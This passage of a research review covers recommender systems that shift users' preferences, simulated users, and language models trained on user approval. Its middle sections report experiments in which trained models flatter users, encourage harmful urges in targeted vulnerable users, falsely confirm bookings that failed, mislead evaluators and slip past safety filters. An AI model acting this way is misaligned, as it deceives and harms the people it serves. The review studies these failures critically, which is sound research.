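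Some learners failed even when selection took place after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between cooperating and getting higher rewards. An agent that switches to defection gains 1/2 once and then gets −1/2 on every later round, while a steady cooperator gets 0. So at any moment, established cooperators score higher than established defectors, even though any agent would do better on that round by defecting.

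The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran plain Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to count only immediate reward. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time. They had to arrange the starting conditions for this; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. Still, setting the horizon to one step in the code did not guarantee myopic behavior.

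### A remedy that worked only in the tests

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, runs many learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Selection compares learners with each other, so the sacrifice helps a competitor. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when there were only ten of them and selection happened at every step.

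The third experiment was a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and put one at the top of the page. Users of that type then became slightly more interested in the top article's topic. Their loyalty to the service also changed in proportion to their interest in the article, so satisfied types visited more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selecting learners for accuracy after every ten steps.

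Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it made the mix of users and their interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left. The faster change might have been a by-product of faster learning, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with less change than ordinary training below 60 per cent accuracy, and with more change above that level. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

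Krueger and colleagues stress that the rule guaranteed users' interests would drift in this environment. They found that selection increased the drift without anyone changing the goal, but only for some settings. For example, loyalty had to change faster than interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news service. The copies of the service soon had different users, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a bad one in another. Without selection, swapping mainly hampered learning. Swapping works when the copies stay interchangeable, which real groups of users do not, so its failure in the news service is probably a better guide to practice than its success in the tests.

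### A recommender that polarizes its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave their recommender a long horizon from the start. Under their definition, which requires no judgment about intent, a recommender exploits *user tampering* if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

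Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated user receives 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user has a separate probability of clicking posts from each source. These probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for a "strong left" user, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for a centrist. The simulation also includes a "moderate left" user and right-wing mirror images of both left-wing users. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the program multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing posts by a random "polarization factor" that averages more than 1, but caps the resulting probability at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from field research by Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

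The recommender received one point per click, and through Q-learning it learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click. By then the user had become more partisan, and the recommender showed left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same phases on users it had not encountered in training. With the centrist user, whose preferences no post could change in this simulation, it showed posts that matched those preferences.

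If posts did not change users, the recommender would have no reason to spend a quarter of the session on posts that a user clicks one time in ten, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition it exploited user tampering. But they deliberately chose a version of Q-learning that provably converges on the optimal policy, so whether the recommender tampers depends mostly on whether tampering increases its reward. That depends on the polarization factor, and the paper specifies only that this factor averages more than 1.

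A rough calculation shows how much hangs on it. Suppose the recommender already knows that it has a strong left user, and let the factor be a fixed number $p$. Thirty left-wing posts earn $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks on average. Opening with $k$ right-wing posts earns

$$0.1k + (30-k)\min(0.4\,p^k,\ 0.75).$$

If $p = 1.1$, seven right-wing posts take the user to the ceiling, and the total rises to almost 18 clicks. If $p = 1.02$, a single right-wing post lowers the total to 11.9, and further ones lower it more. The first opposing post makes up for the clicks it loses only if it makes the user at least 2.6 per cent more likely to click on posts from their own side. The simulation can't show whether the effect on real people is that large, although a trial might.

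Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned strategy with a crude one that picks posts at random for the first third of the session and then repeats whichever source has done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarizing strategy although a milder one was nearly as good. The comparison also means that the recommender gained little from tampering, so a small change to its reward might have been enough to remove the advantage. (The crude strategy polarizes a little too, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.)

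Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted and recommend more detailed simulated users, longer sessions and the deep-learning methods that industry uses. Their experiment still shows that, if people respond strongly enough, a standard algorithm can discover on its own a plan that starts by showing users what they dislike.

### Tastes that drift when no system seeks it

In other models, preferences move just as far although the recommender has no plan to move them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start with a user who keeps seeing the same item. The user's interest in it is a number $\mu$, and the probability of a click is $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, so that an interest of 0 means an even chance. Each time the item appears,

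$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks,} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

On average, interest therefore changes by $\delta(2\phi(\mu_t) - 1)$ per showing. With $\delta = 0.5$, a user who starts at $\mu = 1$ has a 73 per cent chance of clicking, so their interest rises by an average of $0.5 \times 0.46 = 0.23$. At 1.23, the chance is 77 per cent and the next average rise is 0.27. The table shows this average path for three users.

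| Showings so far | Starts keen, $\delta = 0.5$ | Starts averse, $\delta = 0.5$ | Starts keen, $\delta = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 61% |

The first two users start with mild opinions and move towards extreme ones, though the equation contains no recommender with a goal. The third user gets tired of what they click on and drifts back towards indifference. The only difference is the sign of $\delta$, which the modeller chooses. Jiang and colleagues draw $\delta$ for each item at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so interest in about half of their items should drift back towards indifference. However, they state that interest in every item runs to an extreme.

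They then add a recommender that picks 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew each item's $\delta$ and always showed the items with the highest $\delta$. In this model, that strategy also maximizes clicks in the long run. A recommender that knew the user's current interests and showed the items that interested them most was second, followed by two standard learning algorithms. Random recommendation also moved interests, but most slowly. Someone who saw only how the users' interests changed could not tell the first recommender from the others.

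Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a user's response to one item to predict their response to similar ones. Their own model describes each user and each item by a list of features, combines the two lists into a score, and converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. They assume that users like high-scoring items somewhat more than the system predicts and low-scoring items somewhat less. For example, with a score of 0.5 and a user of medium sensitivity, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79 per cent. The system then raises its estimate, but the true chance again exceeds it.

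Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under this assumption the system's picture of the user never stabilizes, but becomes more extreme with every update. They confirm this in simulations that take users' starting tastes from real film and song ratings. These ratings don't test the assumption, because the program generates every later reaction.

The paper also reports a trial on Facebook users whose video recommendations had averaged over 25 per cent borderline nudity for a week. For three weeks, the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for one group of about 37,000 users and left the scores unchanged for another group of the same size. The first group saw less and less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The trial measured what people saw and did rather than what they wanted, so it can't confirm that their tastes had drifted.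 It does suggest that the recommender had been showing them more of this content than was good for engagement. That fits an uncontrolled feedback loop better than a system that raised engagement by changing people's preferences.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026) also shows why a control matters. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and music listening from real Amazon and Last.fm histories, using eight kinds of recommender that they retrained as the data accumulated. They varied the share of choices that users took from the recommender, from none to all. At any given point, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly across items. Over time, however, each user's consumption became more uneven at every level of reliance, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop.

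But the levels include zero, where no user ever takes a recommendation, so the narrowing there must come from somewhere else in the program. The rule for independent choices probably contributes, since it draws 40 per cent of a user's options from generally popular items and 40 per cent from that user's past favourites. The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought every item once has a perfectly even record, and repeat purchases make it less even.

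The same study provides better evidence about concentration across all users, because there the recommenders can be compared with having no recommendations. On the Amazon data, a measure of how unequally purchases were spread across items (0 is perfectly equal, 1 is maximally unequal) was 0.71 without recommendations and reached 0.95 when users chose only from one recommender's suggestions. On the Last.fm data, the differences were mostly small. These are changes in consumption, and the simulated shoppers might still choose differently if offered every item.

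### Language models as users

Since 2023, researchers have also replaced the hand-written user with a language model prompted to act as one. This approach appeals to researchers because they don't have to write an equation for how tastes change. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) traces it to a system called RecAgent and says the early attempts to simulate filter bubbles (the narrowing of what a user is shown) were limited in depth.

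In *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 language-model users reacted to text descriptions of short videos, five per round. The variety of what they watched fell sharply in the first rounds. It later partly recovered when the prompt gave the users a motive for watching, such as entertainment or escapism, but stayed low when the prompt gave them a personality instead. The users given motives also became less satisfied as variety fell and more satisfied as it recovered, so narrowing their viewing did not make them easier to please. Sukiennik and colleagues attribute these changes in satisfaction to boredom.

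Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, with about 5,000 simulated buyers of office products and 20,000 of toys. In each of 15 cycles, every buyer saw five products and picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. Every five cycles, the language model rewrote the buyers' profiles to reflect their choices, using the original profiles as an anchor.

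Recommendations narrowed in most cases, but how much depended on the recommender's design. After 15 cycles with office products, the average overlap between two buyers' lists (where 1 means identical lists) was 0.223 under SASRec, which scores each product separately, and 0.064 under OneRec, a language-model recommender that generates a product's code piece by piece. At one level of toy categories, OneRec's lists stayed more varied than they were at the start.

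These buyers had to choose one of the five products and could not close the app, so a narrow list led to a purchase as surely as a broad one, and the recommender lost nothing by boring people. The profile updates also push toward narrower lists, because a buyer who has seen five staplers and picked one may be described in the next rewrite as someone who likes staplers. Yang and colleagues measured what the recommenders showed, and they trained them to predict the next choice rather than to maximize engagement over a long horizon. Their results are relevant to feedback loops but don't show whether a recommender would learn to change its users to increase engagement.

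Simulating users with language models also introduces assumptions that nobody chose. *Mirroring Users* (2025) criticizes existing simulators for relying on what the language model learned in its general training instead of on records of real users' behaviour. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators that give each user a set of tastes and a separate activity level, which should affect only how long they browse. It found that the activity level also affected the preferences and, through them, the satisfaction scores. In such a simulator, a recommender could appear to have changed what its users want when the experimenter had only made them more active. In Jiang and colleagues' equation, a reader can at least see the assumption and reverse its sign.

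The obvious way to check simulated users is to compare them with real people, but *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons of simulated and human behaviour in interactive settings remain scarce. Studies of influence would also need to compare more than single choices, because a simulated user might pick the same video as a real person today and still respond quite differently to a month of similar videos.

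## Language models trained on user approval

An AI assistant writes its own replies, so it has many more ways than a recommender to influence the person who rates them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a language model learns when its reward is its users' approval. Companies have reasons to train models this way, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users tend to come back.

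### How the training worked

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to generate 128,000 opening prompts across four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, smoking and flight booking.

In each round of training, the model replied to a sample of these prompts. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The program then labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and ignored the rest. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made "thumbs up" replies more likely and "thumbs down" replies less likely. The updated model began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

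This method can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce. It cannot search for clever strategies, and the starting model rarely produced harmful replies. Williams and colleagues were therefore surprised that harmful behaviour took hold within a few rounds and then grew more extreme.

### What the model learned in each setting

In the therapy setting, users described an urge, for example to drink or steal, and gave higher ratings to replies that supported it. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

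In the political setting, the model inferred users' opinions from their questions. It often agreed with them before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. In both settings, the model earned its rating through flattery, by endorsing an urge or opinion the user already had.

The booking setting is an example of deception. Users asked the model to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always returned an error that users could not see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to report bookings it had not made, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

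In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online bingo. After the model's reply, another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the program used that probability to decide at random whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the risk. As in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, an early step changes the person's situation and a later step brings the reward. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to better ratings.

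Only the advice setting records what users go on to do, although the booking model also tried to affect users' decisions by talking them out of a trip. None of the settings measures lasting changes in preferences, because each simulated user exists for only one conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering", which they thought suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values.

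### When only two users in a hundred are vulnerable

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't reward a therapist for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Harmful replies could influence "gameable" users to give good ratings, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each user had a short profile, which described gameable users as, for example, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

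Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly. In a related test, with 10 per cent gameable users in training, the researchers showed the model two profiles of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small hit. When the profile described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model helped him look for other ways to cope.

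A hypothetical example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| Policy, with 2% gameable users | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 7.94 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average across all users by only 0.08 points, which noise could easily hide. But it raises the average among gameable users by 4 points, and training can link that gain to whatever distinguishes them from other users.

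The sign that distinguishes gameable users can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variant, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red. In another, half of the users were gameable, but all users had the same opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a higher average rating than good advice whenever the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 60 per cent, so a model that has to guess will also harm some people who would have preferred good advice.

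Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data (examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies) into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total.

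They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. The first gave the judge a general instruction, the second gave it a set of written principles, and the third had it score harm on a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. The fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

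In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often missed this steering, although its instructions said that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. Such a filter removes the reward only for tricks the judge recognizes.

The filter had a different weakness in the therapy and political settings. The judge removed the worst conversations, and the rest were borderline at most, but the model still learned to produce clearly harmful replies. Presumably, training on mildly indulgent replies pushed it further in the same direction.

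The trained models often did no worse than the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One sycophancy test checks whether a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. In another, the user asks for feedback on a text, such as a poem, that they claim to have written. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users had been gameable, the model's test scores matched the original's. These tests don't include users like those the model had learned to target. In the therapy setting, adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour continued.

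Yet the behaviour also appeared in situations not used in training. For example, the model trained in the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of prompt used in training, but usually only the developer has access to those prompts.

### How far the simulation reaches

All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a few users whose ratings can be gamed are enough, and some real users surely give such ratings. This is a reasonable argument that the incentive exists in practice, but it doesn't show that a company's training would teach a model to exploit it, since real ratings are sparser and noisier, and companies usually train for other goals at the same time.

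The model Williams and colleagues trained is also small by current standards. They found the same pattern in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the first model. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. These experiments can't rule out that stronger models would instead retain more of their safety training.

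The conversations lasted only one or two steps. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably compared with the shorter runs. The experiments therefore show that training can produce flattery and deception that are rewarded within a conversation. They do not show whether it can produce a plan that works slowly, such as building up a habit over weeks.

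### Human raters and an experiment with a flaw

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with an automatic reward that stood in for human judgment, then had people evaluate the results. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another task, student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

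Evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers about stories after the language model was trained with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The accuracy of the answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of the earlier answers and 70.2 per cent of the later ones. In the programming task, they accepted 29.6 per cent of faulty programs before training and 47.9 per cent after.

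*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) weakened what had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. Training could therefore make the arguments sound better but do little to make the answers more accurate.

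When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they kept the new model but cut the stories again. They concluded that the gaming had disappeared in this case too, because they counted a run as gaming only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. This test is too strict, because the original claim was that models become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

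The critique is also limited because it reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full stories either. Even so, the result from Wen and colleagues is now weaker evidence about ordinary training, because it shows that people accept more wrong answers after a model has trained on a task it mostly could not do.

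The booking setting has the same feature, since the tool never works and an honest reply can't lead to a booking. When Chandna and colleagues' model could succeed honestly, it learned to do so. In the therapy setting, by contrast, the model could give good advice, but gameable users rated bad advice higher, so making the model more capable would not remove the incentive to give bad advice.

### Does human approval favour flattery?

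Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already linked sycophancy to human ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and found it in all five AI assistants they tested. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they also showed that human raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, and that training assistants to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made their replies less truthful.

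Later research suggests that this preference depends heavily on who rates the replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of replies in three collections of human judgments. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right.

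The results diverged when users made unjustified moral claims or misjudged a personal conflict. Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users judging replies to their own prompts, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Paid workers acting as users favoured it by 3.4 points. In the collection designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Different people rated different conversations, so the role of the rater may not explain all of the difference. But the pattern fits Williams and colleagues' concern that feedback from users is easier to game than feedback from paid raters.

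Even if raters prefer flattery, that doesn't prove that training on their ratings causes models to flatter. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to imitate example replies, and by the end of that stage they were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

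However, other language models that had been trained on preferences wrote many of the example replies, so some of the flattery may have come indirectly from human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, whereas every model with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues had found high rates of a similar behaviour in text-prediction models, so the result seems to depend on how researchers measure it. Unlike Williams and colleagues, neither group trained a model on its own users' approval.

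An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows more directly that a reward can teach a model to flatter. They trained a small model with another language model as the judge, and varied whether the judge favoured a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. For 20 values they picked as likely to encourage flattery, the trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test conversations when the judge favoured the value and in 36.9 per cent when it favoured the opposite. The gap widened during training. Among randomly chosen values, favouring some increased inappropriate agreement and favouring others reduced it.

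They also tested whether 14 existing models would change how much they agreed depending on the user. Adding a short profile of the user right before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, while adding a profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. So these models already respond to the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model used to pick its targets, though the test can't establish that training on approval is the cause.

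### Training on real users' hearts

In 2025, the year OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, researchers at Meta reported training a language model partly on real users' reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from the latest reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of Williams and colleagues' model, using a reward that combined these predictions with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

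Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, which gave hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

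The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The margin of error for the 9.7 per cent increase reaches almost to zero, and it is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model said goodbye frequently because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish.

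Training on real approval produced feedback gaming in a much larger model, but the gaming was fairly superficial. Han and colleagues did not report anything like the targeted harm in the therapy setting. The helpfulness and safety scores may have prevented such harm, or it may not have raised the rate of hearts. They might also have missed it, because they looked for changes mainly by reading examples and measuring how positive the tone was. They acknowledge that this can overlook finer changes.

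The cheerful tone may also make the chatbot less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer make more errors, especially when users state their own beliefs. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on the hearts would have done little to discourage such errors.

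For future work, they suggest rewarding longer-term signals such as trust or whether users return. That might discourage needless goodbyes, but it would also reward the model for encouraging habits that keep people coming back.

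## Trials of recommendations and feeds with human participants

Simulated users change only as their program allows. To learn how much real people change, researchers randomly assign them to different recommendations or feeds and compare the groups. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the recommendations or feeds. Most of these trials measure political attitudes, some measure beliefs or habits, and few measure what people want.

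### Ratings, ads and habits

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) came closest to measuring preferences. The researchers ran three laboratory experiments on the predicted ratings that recommenders display. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching, and their ratings moved towards the prediction they had seen. The researchers found that the effect was linear, so doubling the distortion in the displayed rating made the shift in people's own ratings about twice as large.

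A system could benefit from this without any foresight. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, the system displays a prediction of four, and viewers move a quarter of the way towards the displayed rating. The viewer now gives 3.25 stars, and the system's measured error falls from 1 star to 0.75. If its reward were the rating, it could display five stars and get 3.5. But a rating is only a report of a preference. Viewers may have enjoyed the programme as much as they would have anyway and used the displayed number to decide what "four stars" means. We can't tell from the ratings whether they would choose a similar programme the following week.

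Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured a longer-lasting change at Google. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they studied how search users learn to notice or ignore ads. While two groups see different ads, they have different things to click on, so comparing their clicks can't establish whether the users have changed. The researchers therefore showed two groups different ads for a while, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks was due to a difference between the users. The team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the change. Relevant ads that led to good pages made people more willing to click later, and poor ads made them less willing.

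This looks more like users learning what ads are worth than developing a new taste for them. It also resembles the clickbait example, because a company that counted only today's clicks would show too many ads and wear out its users' attention. After these and similar studies, Google halved the number of search ads it showed mobile users.

Habits can change without any change in what people would approve of. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some phone users to cut down on social media for a limited time. Those users still used it less than before after the payments stopped, which suggests that using an app today makes a person more likely to use it tomorrow. Use also fell substantially when the researchers let people limit their own future screen time. So apps gain some time through habit that their users would rather have spent elsewhere.

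### Slanted videos and the choices people make next

Most trials of feeds and recommendations are about politics. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, while for the other group the recommendations were evenly split. The average visit lasted 23 minutes.

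The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them picked liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced recommendations, about the difference expected if people clicked at random. Liberals who received slanted recommendations picked liberal videos 6 points more often than those who received balanced ones.

Nearly all the effects on attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were small and came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95 per cent interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extended to 0.04. An effect that large would be equivalent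 to 16 per cent of them moving one step on every five-point question.

The experiment also comes close to testing whether people would choose differently from a full range of options. Liu and colleagues showed some moderates a conservative opening video and others a liberal one. When the later recommendations were balanced, both groups chose liberal videos about equally often. Their choices diverged only when the recommendations were slanted, which meant the groups were choosing from different sets of videos. One video apparently did not change what moderates wanted to watch next, but this doesn't show what a year of such videos would do.

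In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed constant. Liu and colleagues had to construct the escalating sequences themselves, because in the recommendations they had collected, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But they had collected these recommendations without any personal viewing history, so we can't tell from their data where YouTube leads viewers when it uses their history to personalize recommendations.

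### When content matters more than length

The short exposure of 23 minutes can't fully explain the small effects, because a trial on X changed attitudes in a week. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked 1,256 American users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

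The main measure was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Compared with their controls, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Raising exposure by 23 per cent had about as large an effect as cutting it by 91 per cent, although the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably in size.

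Participants' answers to questions placed inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness of about four or five points on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on these emotions, so the changes probably faded quickly. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the warmer or colder feelings towards the other party lasted.

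An earlier trial changed users' feeds for three months but had less effect on their attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes this trial, which moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the trial detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The new feed contained more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. These changes may have pushed people in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues' treatment was narrower but more concentrated, because they changed one feature of the feed that they had reason to think polarizing. Other trials in the Meta project, which limited reshared posts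 or posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization.

A larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from credible outlets on both sides. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and the fifth replaced them with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats.

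Across all five, an index of *affective polarization*, meaning dislike of the other party relative to one's own, fell by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. If the two degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found had been added every week, the total after half a year would have been more than fifty. The treatments and measures differ, and the extension could change only desktop feeds, but the comparison suggests that the effects level off early. Stray and colleagues also think the effect they measured had stabilized, since users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

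The ranking that added news reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. So a feed can make people feel warmer towards their opponents without teaching them much, or at least not anything the survey covered.

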